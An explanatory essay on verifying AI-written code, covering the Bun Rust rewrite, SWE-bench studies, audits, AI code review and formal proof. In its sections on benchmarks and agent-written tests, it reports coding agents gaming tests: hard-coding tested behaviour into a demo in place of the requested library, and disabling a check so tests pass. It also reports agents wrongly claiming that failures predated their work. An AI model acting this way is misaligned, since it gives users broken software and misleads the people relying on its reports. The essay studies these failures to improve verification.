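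In July, Sumner counted 19 known regressions (things that worked before the rewrite and then broke) and said the team had fixed them all. He also counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version no longer had. A customer's experience supports part of that claim. Prisma, which runs a hosting service on Bun, reports that a script that leaks memory passed 900 MiB after about 96 repetitions on the last Zig version, but peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 repetitions on the Rust version.

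### Kelley's objection

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, replied the next day in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*. Kelley (2026) asks why the test suite missed so many bugs in the old code if it is good enough to rely on for approving a million lines of new code. Kelley is not neutral either, since Bun used to donate $60,000 a year to Zig's foundation and relations between the two projects had broken down.

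Whether the objection succeeds depends on the kind of fault.

| Fault | Would the suite reveal it? | Would Rust's compiler reject it? |
|---|---|---|
| The translation changes behaviour that a test checks | Yes | Rarely |
| Ordinary Rust code uses memory after releasing it | Only if a test triggers it | Yes |
| The same fault in "unsafe" code or in memory handed to a C library | Only if a test triggers it | No |
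| The translation changes behaviour that no test checks | No | Rarely |
| The code gives the right answer too slowly | Only if a test measures time | No |

Memory faults explain much of what puzzles Kelley. Many of them occur only with rare timing or in code that handles errors, so the code had passed the test suite for years despite them. Rust's compiler now rejects most of them before any test runs, but not all, because about 4 percent of the new code was in unsafe blocks in July and Bun still depends on large C and C++ libraries. In one case, the new code called a C library to close a connection later but released the connection's memory immediately. The code compiled, but an AI reviewer found the fault before the merge.

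Neither the test suite nor the compiler caught the 19 regressions. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. Zig's "assert" check runs in every build, while Rust's "debug_assert!" is removed from release builds, along with any code inside it. One "debug_assert!" contained the code that added a file to the live-reloading system, so live reloading worked in development builds but sometimes broke in released ones.

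In another regression, an agent had set a limit to 64, with a comment marking it as a placeholder until a later phase of the work. Nobody replaced it, and the number of long filenames that Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, which was too few for some real projects. The tests missed this fault, but someone reading the file could have caught it from the comment.

Sumner's release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) describe two more faults that a compiler would accept and ordinary tests could easily miss. When a program contacted a secure website, it could check the site's certificate against a user-supplied name instead of the site's real address. Printing an object took time proportional to the square of its number of properties, so an object with 16,000 properties took 140 milliseconds, compared with 3.2 after the fix. The Zig version may have had both faults too.

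Kelley is therefore right that a suite can pass when the code has bugs. But in a translation, the suite is mainly needed to check that the new program still does what the old one did. If it misses a bug in Rust that it also missed in Zig, users are no worse off. Sumner also relied on AI agents' reviews of every change and on his own comparison of much of the Rust with the original, though Kelley calls the new code unreviewed. The next section discusses how much the AI reviews are worth.

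Sumner and Kelley also disagree about whether the team fuzzed Bun before the rewrite. Sumner writes that it did so around the clock, while Kelley recalls the team saying on calls that it fuzzed nothing. If Kelley is right, some of the old bugs may have survived because nobody had used fuzzing, the method most likely to find them.

Few AI-written programs start with Bun's advantages. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely names three conditions for repeating the project: a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well, an extremely robust test suite, and a willingness to spend heavily on AI without knowing how well it will work. A program that agents write from scratch has no earlier version to compare it with, and often its only tests are those the agents wrote.

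### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Researchers have measured how often tests accept wrong code, mostly with SWE-bench, a benchmark for coding agents. Each task is a problem reported in an open-source Python project. The agent writes a patch, and the benchmark runs tests that the project's developers wrote when they fixed the same problem. Most studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people screened for unfair tests.

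*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examines passing patches from three agents. The benchmark had run only the test files that the developers changed in their own fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's tests, 7.8 percent of the patches failed. They then had a language model write tests meant to pass on only one of the two patches, the agent's or the developers'. These tests exposed a difference in behaviour in 29.6 percent of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they checked 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6 percent of them certainly wrong.

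One of the wrong patches was for a mathematics library that falsely reported imaginary coordinates when automatic evaluation was off. The agent disabled the check whenever evaluation was off. That removed the false error and the tests passed, but with evaluation off the library now accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used coverage and mutation testing to strengthen the benchmark. They had a model write tests for relevant lines that no existing test ran. They also had it write plausible but wrong patches that passed the tests, then add tests to reject those patches. This produced stronger tests for 50.2 percent of the 500 tasks. The top 30 agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of these (19.8 percent) failed the stronger ones. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

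One of these tasks required Django, a toolkit for building websites, to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used the password "secret". Twenty-five patches passed it but failed when the password was a number. The original test ran the faulty line, so full coverage would not have revealed the problem.

The number of wrong patches that researchers find depends on how thoroughly they check. An earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), added tests to only 10 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found 169 wrong patches among those that had passed the benchmark. Agents can now do some of this checking. For *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026), researchers gave OpenAI's Codex programming problems, along with one correct solution to each, and had it look for inputs that would make other people's submissions fail. Among 20,375 submissions,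 it found 589 (2.9 percent) that gave wrong answers even though the official tests had accepted them. Five agents together found at least 906.

A failed test can also be misleading. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used a panel of automated judges to look for tests that require something the task description doesn't mention. The panel flagged 23 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35 percent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder version. Some failing patches may therefore be reasonable solutions to the task as described to the agent. Yu and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by rewriting tests that depended on details of the developers' own fix, but some of their 2,184 rejections may still be unfair.

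Wang et al. and Yu et al. studied agents from 2025 or earlier, so the rates they report don't describe current models. They also assessed only the code's behaviour. Maintainers reject many patches that pass the tests, sometimes because the code is wrong and sometimes because it is messy or doesn't fit the project.

### When the same agent writes the code and the tests

An agent that misunderstands a request can put the same mistake into both the program and its tests, so the tests pass anyway. An agent that understands the request may still write tests too weak to detect many faults. In *TestSuiteBench*, Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents detailed written specifications of 165 applications and asked for a complete test suite for each. They ran the suites on faulty versions of each application, 74 on average, each with a single requirement broken. Separately, they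 had the agents build the applications from the same specifications and checked the results with a strong reference suite.

| Model | Faulty versions that its tests detected | Reference tests that its own programs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 66.8% |
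| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 65.4% |

The agents were much better at building the programs than at testing them. Most of their tests were valid, meaning that a correct program would pass them, but the suites left out many combinations of inputs. One specification required a "run" command to accept several files, and a faulty version ignored every file after the first. GPT-5.6 Sol's test supplied only one file, so the faulty version passed. Someone reading these suites would see many sensible tests and could easily overestimate how much they check.

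*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents extend 73 software features in stages and checked each stage with hidden tests. In 73.8 percent of the stages, the last test the agent ran had passed. Of those stages, 52.7 percent passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4 percent of all stages and 45.2 percent of stages where the agent's last test had failed. The result of an agent's last test was therefore almost no guide to whether its work was correct.

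In 87.5 percent of the stages that ended with a failing test, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. The agent had checked this by running the test on the earlier code in only 7.2 percent of those cases.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, measured what happens when nobody checks an agent's work before giving it the next request. They gave ten agents 280 chains of 20 requests from real projects, each request building on the code from the last. On average, the agents finished 51 percent of the chains with all the hidden tests passing. The agents usually submitted their work once their own tests passed. Requests that started from broken code failed about twice as often as those that started from sound code.

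The hidden tests could also help the agents. When Cuadron and Gupta told the agents only that "verification failed" after each failure and let them try one repair, the agents completed 59 percent of the chains. The message gave no details, but it came from a check that didn't depend on the agent's misunderstanding. Naming the failing tests helped more than repeating that message.

Another risk is that an agent given the tests in advance can pass them without building what was asked for. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes agents that had to write a software library and could run the tests used to grade it. They passed by building the tested behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program, while the library went unused or didn't exist. Without the tests, they left the library incomplete. Keeping some tests hidden makes agents less likely to write code just to pass them, but the developer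 still has to check that the tests run the part of the program that people will use.

Mocks, which are stand-ins for parts of a program, can cause a similar problem. A test of the invoice page might replace the storage code with a mock that always returns an invoice belonging to the logged-in customer. The test would pass even if the real page showed customers other people's invoices. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that coding agents were more likely than other contributors to add mocks when they changed a project's code. Mocks are often useful, for instance to avoid charging a real credit card, but a suite also needs some tests that run the real parts together.

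### How many clean runs show that a program is reliable

To estimate how often a program fails, a tester has to draw inputs at random from those users will supply, for example by replaying a random selection of recorded requests. By the rule of three, if *n* such runs all succeed, the 95 percent upper bound on the chance of failure per run is about 3/*n*. For 30,000 runs, that is about 1 in 10,000. Bun's 1.4 million comparisons don't show that the program fails less than once in a million uses, because its developers chose them and users will do other things.

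| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time at one run per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

The runs have to be independent, and something has to check each result correctly. If the check recognises only half of all failures, the tester needs twice as many runs. The count restarts whenever the program changes, unless the tester can show that the change doesn't affect reliability. An agent that rewrites part of a program every hour would never leave it unchanged long enough to complete the 30,000 runs in the table. The 100 billion fuzzing runs on Bun's parsers don't count towards such a bound, because fuzzers generate inputs unlike those of ordinary users and mostly detect crashes.

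Even 30,000 clean runs are less reassuring than they sound. A program with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 that people use a million times a day will fail about 100 times a day. And suppose the tester initially considered every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. After *n* clean runs, the probability that the next *m* will also be clean is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1).

If a program has run 30,000 times without failing, the chance that it will get through the next 30,000 runs without failing is almost exactly one half. To be confident that a program will work without trouble for a long time, the tester needs to test it without trouble for much longer than that, or have other reasons to trust it.

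Testing can't establish the reliability that passenger aircraft need. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the usual requirement for civil airliners as less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Under the rule of three, showing this by testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one computer, or 34 years on 10,000 computers running in parallel.

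Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider two ways around this. The first is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as developers fix faults, but Butler and Finelli show that these models also require too much testing. The second is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority result. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 runs, and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same run only once in 10 billion. But different programmers often make the same mistakes, and confirming independence at such low rates would take an impossible amount of testing. Independence is even harder to assume when the same language model writes every version.

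Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody can confirm numerically that software has reached such levels, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The software may still be reliable enough, but test runs alone can't prove it. Most applications need far less reliability. An online shop may be able to tolerate one failed order in 10,000, and a night of well-chosen test runs can provide evidence that its software meets that standard.

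### Martin's practice of not reading the code

On July 23, 2026, Robert C. Martin, author of the programming manual *Clean Code*, wrote on X that he did "not read any of the code written by my agents". He argued that if he read it, he would lose the speed that agents provide. He relied instead on several kinds of tests, coverage and quality measurements, mutation testing and other constraints, and had "very high confidence" in the code that passed.

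This method is much stronger than accepting an agent's claim that its work is finished. Mutation testing in particular would expose suites like those in *TestSuiteBench*, which look thorough but leave many faults undetected. But mutation testing can't detect a mistake that the program and its tests share. If an agent wrongly limits the shop's discount to levels 3 and 4, it may also write a test that requires a level 2 customer to pay full price. Every harmful change to the function could then make some test fail, giving a perfect mutation score, while level 2 customers still pay too much.

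The Gherkin tests on Martin's list are a partial remedy. They describe expected behaviour in ordinary language, such as "Given a level 2 member, when they buy an item for $100, then they pay $90." Someone who knows the shop can check that sentence without being able to program. Reading such scenarios takes much less time than reading the code and may expose more misunderstandings. The reader would still have to notice which scenarios are missing, and would learn little about whether the code will be easy to change. Martin's post gives no defect rates, so readers can't tell from it whether his confidence is justified.

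Mark Seemann, a programmer who writes about software design, discusses the post in *Releasing AI-generated software* (2026) and notes that Martin has since scaled back his use of this apparatus. Seemann first asked how anyone could know that unread code was correct, but then dismissed the question as the reflex of "an old programmer", since people who read code have always missed faults in it. He writes that tests also have gaps, and that the most common mistake in writing them is to leave out a case without realising it.

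Seemann therefore thinks it is fair to judge a process run by AI by whether it produces fewer serious errors than one run by people. He sees no reason in principle why it couldn't, but doesn't claim that it does yet. The discount experiment supports his point that reading is a low standard, since half the reviewers missed a defect that a one-line test would have exposed. But that test would have helped only if somebody had thought to check level 2 and had known the rule.

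Seemann still worries about who takes the blame. Even a process that made fewer errors than any human team would sometimes release a serious one, and a court may hold the person who approved the release responsible. He imagines a trial in which the developer protests that the language model wrote the bug, and the judge replies that only the developer can go to prison.

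## Audits, automated analysis and formal proof

Whoever approves a release may later have to explain why they thought the software was safe. "The tests passed and I read a few files" is a weak explanation because it leaves out what the reader was looking for and which parts nobody examined, both of which an auditor records.

An audit differs from a spot-check in four ways. The auditor first states the scope, which is the exact version of the code and the parts to examine. They then write a threat model, which describes who might attack the software and what that person can already do, or, if the worry is accidents, a failure model, which lists what could go wrong. They record everything they covered, including the parts where they found nothing. They are also independent of the author, so they are less likely to share the author's mistaken assumptions. Independence is a matter of degree,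 since the owner of the software usually pays the auditor.

### A security audit, step by step

Suppose the owner of the online shop hires someone to find out whether customers can get at each other's data.

1. Fix the scope. They agree on one commit of the website and its settings, and leave out the warehouse system and the payment company's servers.
2. Write the threat model. The attacker has an ordinary customer account and can send the website any request, but can't log in to its servers.
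3. List the ways in. The auditor has the program print every web address it responds to. There are 40, and 12 of them return customer data.
4. Examine each one. For each of the 12, the auditor follows a request through the code until they find the check that the data belongs to the visitor, or establish that there isn't one.
5. Confirm the findings. The auditor logs in as one customer and requests another's invoice. If the invoice appears, the fault is real.
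6. Report. The auditor describes each fault, how serious it is and how to reproduce it, and attaches a table of the 12 addresses and a list of what they left out.
7. Check the repairs. The auditor repeats each attack on the corrected version and looks for the same mistake elsewhere.

An auditor who works this way would probably find the invoice fault, because they start from a requirement and follow it through every file involved. They can also find missing code, because an address without a check leaves a gap in the table.

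Auditors could still miss a copy of the database on a public server or a dishonest employee, but anyone who reads the audit's scope and threat model can see that. The result also applies only to the commit they examined. If agents rewrite the login code the next day, the auditors have to review it again.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) describes CrossAudit, a system in which one model writes code and a model from a different vendor audits it. When the code passes, CrossAudit issues a receipt that ties the verdict to the exact commit, the version of the auditor's instructions and a digest of the findings, which is a short code calculated from their text that changes if anyone alters it. CrossAudit also separates "verified" findings, which an ordinary program can reproduce, from "raised" ones, which depend on a model's reading. A receipt is good evidence of what the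 auditor examined and reported, but not of how well it audited the code.

### Assurance cases

An audit report is mostly a list of faults, but someone about to rely on a program wants reasons to believe that it is safe. An assurance case is a written argument for a stated property, with three parts:

- Claim: No customer can read another customer's invoice.
- Argument: Invoices leave the system only through three web addresses, each of which checks the owner before sending anything, and nobody can reach the database except through the website.
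- Evidence: The printed list of addresses, tests that try to fetch somebody else's invoice through each of the three, and the server settings that block other connections to the database.

Each piece of evidence supports a particular step of the argument, so a critic can see which step to challenge. If the shop also sends invoices by email, the first step is false, and the claim may be false even though every test passes. If the argument is only that "the code is clean and the tests pass", nobody can tell which claim the tests are supposed to support.

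An assurance case can be persuasive and still be wrong. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave published an official review of the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, with 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which is an assurance case about accidents. Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote it had missed serious dangers, partly because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A reviewer should therefore try to refute an assurance case, not just check that all the documents are there.

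### Estimating what two reviewers missed

An auditor who has found 20 defects would like to know how many are left. A second auditor, working separately, makes an estimate possible. Suppose the second one finds 15 defects, and 10 of these are also on the first auditor's list. The second auditor has found half of the first one's 20. If they found half of all the defects too, their 15 are half the total, and the total is 30. In general, if two reviewers find *a* and *b* defects and have *m* in common,

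estimated total = *a* × *b* / *m* = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different defects, so about 5 remain. This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, which ecologists use to count animals by catching some, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections.

The estimate is rough even when its assumptions hold. With numbers this small, chance alone leaves a plausible range of 25 to about 36 defects. A false alarm that appears on only one list also makes the estimate too high, because it adds to *a* or *b* but not to *m*.

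Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If the two auditors have 14 defects in common instead of 10, the estimated total drops to 20 × 15 / 14, or about 21. They have found 21 between them, so almost none would appear to be left, even if the program had 50 more of a kind that neither auditor can recognise.

The estimate can also be wrong when some defects are easier to find than others. Suppose a program has 20 obvious defects and 20 subtle ones, and each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of finding each obvious defect and a 10 percent chance of finding each subtle one. On average, each reviewer finds 20 defects, and about 16 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 24, which would leave fewer than one undiscovered, but the reviewers have missed about 16.

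The formula can be checked against an experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), because the true number of errors is known. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short texts, a third of them Python code and the rest technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. In a fresh session, Opus 4.6 found 56 of the 150 errors. GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Opus had also found. From these numbers, the formula gives a total of about 102 errors. The two models found 85 different errors between them, so by the formula's estimate they missed about 17, but they had missed 65.

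If the two results had been unrelated, the models would have had about 24 errors in common instead of 35. Across its reviews, Opus found 48 percent of the factual errors but only 13 percent of the failures to handle the context of use. Song matched findings to errors automatically and didn't check the matches by hand, so the exact counts may be off.

A small overlap between two lists of real defects is therefore a useful warning that many more remain, but a large overlap is weak evidence that few are left.

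### How much AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer can read every file, so it avoids the sampling error of a spot-check. It can still miss defects or flag sound code, so the strength of its evidence depends on how often it does each.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result. The researchers collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects, each with a bug that somebody later confirmed and fixed. AI agents reviewed the changes without being told there was a bug. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9 percent of the bugs in its five highest-ranked comments, at an average cost of $2.97 and about ten minutes per review. Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, identified 47.7 percent.

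The study took 500 bugs from review comments and 500 from repairs made after the merge, so by design human reviewers had caught half of them. Opus 5 found 79.6 percent of the bugs that the reviewers had caught and 64.2 percent of those they had missed, so people and model together caught 82.1 percent. The two-reviewer formula is more accurate here than with Song's pair of models, but it still underestimates how many bugs both missed. It predicts 82, whereas the actual number was 179, not counting bugs that nobody ever found.

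Like human readers, the agents had trouble finding faults that can't be seen in any single file. Their odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the changed lines as when finding it required reading other files, knowing the project or running the program. In two large private repositories at one company, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines, their results were up to 25.5 percent worse. The agents could run code, but Opus 5 did so in fewer than 10 percent of its steps. The agents sometimes relied on misleading comments and descriptions. Human reviewers were better at catching maintenance problems.

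Other benchmarks give lower rates. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), review agents found about 40 percent of the issues that human reviewers had raised. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested older models on 174 pull requests, each with one known defect, and the best model found about a third of the defects. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial review tool, found only 8.1 percent, although 78.0 percent of its comments were useful. A team that judged the tool by whether its comments made sense would think well of it but still merge most of the defects.

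These rates leave out how often a reviewer objects to sound code. Dong measured this as well as how often a reviewer caught defects. A small Claude model wrote short Python functions, and Dong kept 110 that passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones, along with 150 correct functions. A GPT-5.6 model read each function eight times. It flagged 30.0 percent of the defective functions and 16.0 percent of the correct ones at least once. A single reading flagged 10.7 percent of the defective functions. In *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), additional reviewers likewise found more of the key bugs but raised more false alarms.

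Suppose 120 of 1,000 functions are defective. A reviewer with Dong's rates would flag 36 of the defective functions and 141 of the correct ones, so only one flag in five would be right. Of the 823 functions the reviewer didn't flag, 84 would be defective. Passing the review would lower a function's chance of being defective from 12 percent to 10 percent. Dong's cases were hard, since every defective function had already passed some tests, but most code that reaches review has too.

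The AI auditor's instructions also affected the results. On 56 of the defective functions, adding a sentence that told the auditor to look for what the visible tests didn't cover raised the number flagged in a single reading from 10 to 25. With scientific programs, the auditor flagged 68.7 percent of the correct ones when the task description opened with the whole research problem, and some of its complaints were that one step didn't solve the whole problem. When Dong specified that the step was what to audit, that rate fell to 36.0 percent, but the share of defective programs flagged also fell, from 87.7 to 72.8 percent.

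Some defects can't be found by comparing code with its description, because the description doesn't fully specify what the code should do. Three groups of models failed to flag 57 defective functions in any of their readings. Two AI raters judged that for 44 of these, the written task didn't settle what behavior the hidden test required. Even a more careful reviewer would need to ask somebody what those functions were supposed to do.

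### Whether a model should review its own work

Human auditors are supposed to be independent of the author, and a model that reviews its own code seems not to be. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested this on 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution, and a reviewer, which couldn't run the code, returned either the same program or a corrected one. The table gives the share of final programs that passed hidden tests.

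| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own programs by reviewing them, while Opus repaired three of its own and broke three others. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Opus's programs, it repaired three and broke thirteen. Whichever model wrote the first draft, the final pass rate was about 90 percent when Opus reviewed and about 84 percent when GPT-5.5 did. In this experiment, the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it had written the code itself. The results may differ if the reviewer only comments, or can test a correction before making it.

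Song also found no significant overall difference between Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 reviewing it. But the two models found partly different errors. One review by each caught 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Opus caught 64. On the texts for which all the reviews succeeded, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

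A model from another company may make the same mistakes. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, had ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each write the same three office scripts. Of 17 kinds of security flaw in the scripts, nine appeared in code from all three tools. The sample is very small, and a single AI reviewer chose the flaws.

The case for starting a new session is stronger. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models tended to judge their own code more favourably in the conversation where they had written it than in a new one. In Song's data the difference was too small to rule out chance, but starting a new session takes little effort.

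Models also differ in how serious a problem must be before they reject the code. In one of Dong's comparisons, a stronger model from the same vendor as the code's author flagged far fewer defective functions than the GPT-5.6 model, but it also flagged only 3.3 percent of the correct ones. When Dong counted every criticism, not only those the auditor rated as serious enough to block the code, the same-vendor model flagged more of the defective functions. It had apparently rated many problems as minor, so counting only blocking verdicts would understate how many it detected.

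### Old flaws in Firefox

AI reviewers have found many flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser that earlier readers and tools missed. In Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), a member of an Anthropic security team describes the browser's code as "scrutinized by security researchers for decades, fuzzed continuously". Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the code in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity.

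Mozilla then built its own system, which three of its engineers describe in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Mozilla had tried AI audits before, with models such as GPT-4, but they produced too many false alarms to be practical. The new agents had to write and run a test case that demonstrated each suspected bug, which filtered out most speculative reports.

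The work followed much the same steps as a human audit. Mozilla told each agent which file to search. Some of the attacks were on the sandbox, the barrier that keeps a hostile web page away from the rest of the computer. For these, Mozilla assumed that the attacker already controlled the process inside the sandbox, and agents could change code inside it but not outside. Mozilla's staff then removed duplicates, rated each bug and fixed it.

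Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 bugs that Claude Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. One bug was 15 years old, another was 20 years old, and a third was triggered by a table with more than 65,535 rows, which overflowed a 16-bit counter. Random testing had missed that third bug for years. Across all sources, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code.

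A high rating means ordinary browsing could trigger the bug. Mozilla doesn't usually check whether an attacker could exploit it, and most attackers would need to combine several bugs to take over a computer. Mozilla said in a statement quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The model's advantage was that it could search a lot of code quickly.

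The agents' logs also gave Mozilla evidence of the code's strengths. Security researchers had previously escaped the sandbox by changing certain shared objects, so Mozilla made those objects unchangeable. The logs showed that the agents tried the same attack many times and failed each time. A reader who opens a file and sees nothing wrong has no comparable record of what they tried.

Even so, the audit didn't find everything. In November, OpenAI reported 81 more flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026), though some may be in code that Mozilla wrote after the first audit. The two-reviewer formula can't estimate how many remain, because Mozilla had already fixed the earlier bugs and the second model couldn't find them again.

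Anthropic and OpenAI both sell the models involved, so Mozilla's repairs are better evidence than either company's praise for its product. Counts of published vulnerabilities are still a poor way to compare programs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) point out in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that software companies don't have to publish an entry for every flaw they find themselves. Mozilla also used to group many such flaws under one entry and now lists them separately, which raises its count without making Firefox less secure.

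### Static analysis and "Broken by Default"

Static analysis means using a program to examine code without running it. The simplest tools search for suspicious patterns, such as a call to a function that programmers often misuse. More elaborate ones trace how data moves and warn if text from a web form can reach a database command unchecked. These tools apply the same rules to every file, but they find only what the rules describe. No standard tool would report the shop's pricing defect, because no general rule requires a discount for level 2 customers.

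Tools can also miss well-known kinds of fault. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, looked at a common line in programs written in C:

```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

This reserves memory for *n* four-byte whole numbers. If the computer does the multiplication in 32 bits, it keeps only the remainder after dividing by 2³². With *n* = 2³⁰ + 1, the product is 2³² + 4 and the remainder is 4, so the program reserves room for one number. It may then write more than a billion, overwriting whatever comes next in memory.

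Blain and Noiseux found such values with Z3, a solver. It takes a set of logical and arithmetic conditions and looks for values that satisfy all of them, or shows that none exist. Their analyser, COBALT, first searched for suspicious lines and then used Z3 to check whether any *n* could make the product smaller than *n*. A solution such as 2³⁰ + 1 proves that the overflow is possible under the stated conditions.

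The conditions still have to match the real program. Most current computers do this multiplication in 64 bits, where that value of *n* causes no overflow, and an earlier line might prevent *n* from getting so large. The researchers built demonstrations for seven selected findings of various kinds, and six of the attacks or crashes worked. These results support those six findings, but not every finding with a proof.

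Blain and Noiseux had seven models write 3,500 programs and found at least one vulnerability in 55.8 percent. The 500 prompts were all for security-critical tasks, so this figure doesn't estimate how often AI-generated code is insecure in general. There were 100 prompts for each of five groups of weaknesses, and two groups concerned memory and integer arithmetic, where the faulty line is especially common. Schreiber and Tippe's figure for ordinary files credited to AI was 12.1 percent. Blain and Noiseux also left out the strongest models of the time.

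On an earlier set of 250 programs, two widely used tools, Semgrep and Bandit, together flagged only 19 (7.6 percent). COBALT had solver proofs for flaws in 90 programs. Six industry tools together flagged 2 of those 90, both because the program also used a text-joining function that one tool warns about, and CodeQL flagged none.

The comparison favours COBALT, which Blain and Noiseux's company makes. Blain and Noiseux started from the flaws that COBALT had proved, so a flaw that only the other tools could detect wouldn't appear among the 90. But the result shows that a clean report from several respected tools is weak evidence about a kind of flaw they don't check for.

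The researchers then gave 89 of the programs with proven flaws back to the models that had written them and asked for a security review. The models recognised 70 (78.7 percent) as vulnerable. Asking for a review can therefore bring out knowledge that a model didn't use while writing the code. Because every program in this test was faulty, the false alarm rate is unknown, and a model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 100 percent.

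Conventional tools and AI reviewers can make up for some of each other's gaps. Dong tested both on scientific reports. A conventional program caught all 49 reports in which a number disagreed with its source, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared everywhere. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. Surikov had models repair their own security-sensitive Python code. With comments from an AI reviewer, the models reduced the warnings from CodeQL and Bandit by 42 percent, and by 57 percent when they also saw the two tools' original warnings.

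But 15 to 22 percent of the repairs introduced a new kind of warning, so repairs need checking as much as the original code does. The same two tools produced the warnings and checked the repairs, so any flaw that neither could detect would have been missed.

### Formal proof

A formal proof can establish that a program has a stated property for every possible input. Somebody first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A proof checker then accepts the program only if the specification follows logically from the code. Here is the shop's discount rule in Dafny, a programming language with such a checker built in:

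```dafny
function PercentToPay(level: int): int
  ensures 2 <= level <= 4 ==> PercentToPay(level) == 90
  ensures level < 2 || level > 4 ==> PercentToPay(level) == 100
{
  if level == 3 || level == 4 then 90 else 100
}
```

The two lines that begin with "ensures" are the specification. They require customers at levels 2 to 4 to pay 90 percent of the price and everyone else to pay 100 percent. The arrow means "implies". The last line inside the braces is the code, which has the familiar defect.

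Dafny normally uses Z3, the solver from "Broken by Default", to check in effect whether any whole number from 2 to 4 makes the function return something other than 90. The number 2 does, so Dafny rejects the function. If the programmer changes the condition to "2 <= level <= 4", no number breaks either rule, and Dafny accepts it. The result holds for every whole number, and no test suite could try them all because there are infinitely many.

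The guarantee covers only what the specification contains. If its author also believes that the discount starts at level 3 and writes "3 <= level" in the first rule and "level < 3" in the second, Dafny will accept the faulty code. If the author leaves out the second rule, a function that gives everybody the discount will pass. Neither rule covers how fast the function runs or whether the rest of the website supplies the right customer's level. The guarantee also depends on the checker, the compiler that turns the code into machine instructions, and the hardware working correctly.

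Proving a large program correct used to take too much work for almost everyone. The best-known example of such a proof is for seL4, a small operating-system core that people, not AI, wrote and verified. The original proof, which seL4's developers announced in 2009, ran to some 200,000 lines, covered about 8,700 lines of C and had taken about 20 person-years. It showed that the C code did what the specification required, but the developers had to assume that the compiler, some hand-written machine code and the hardware worked correctly.

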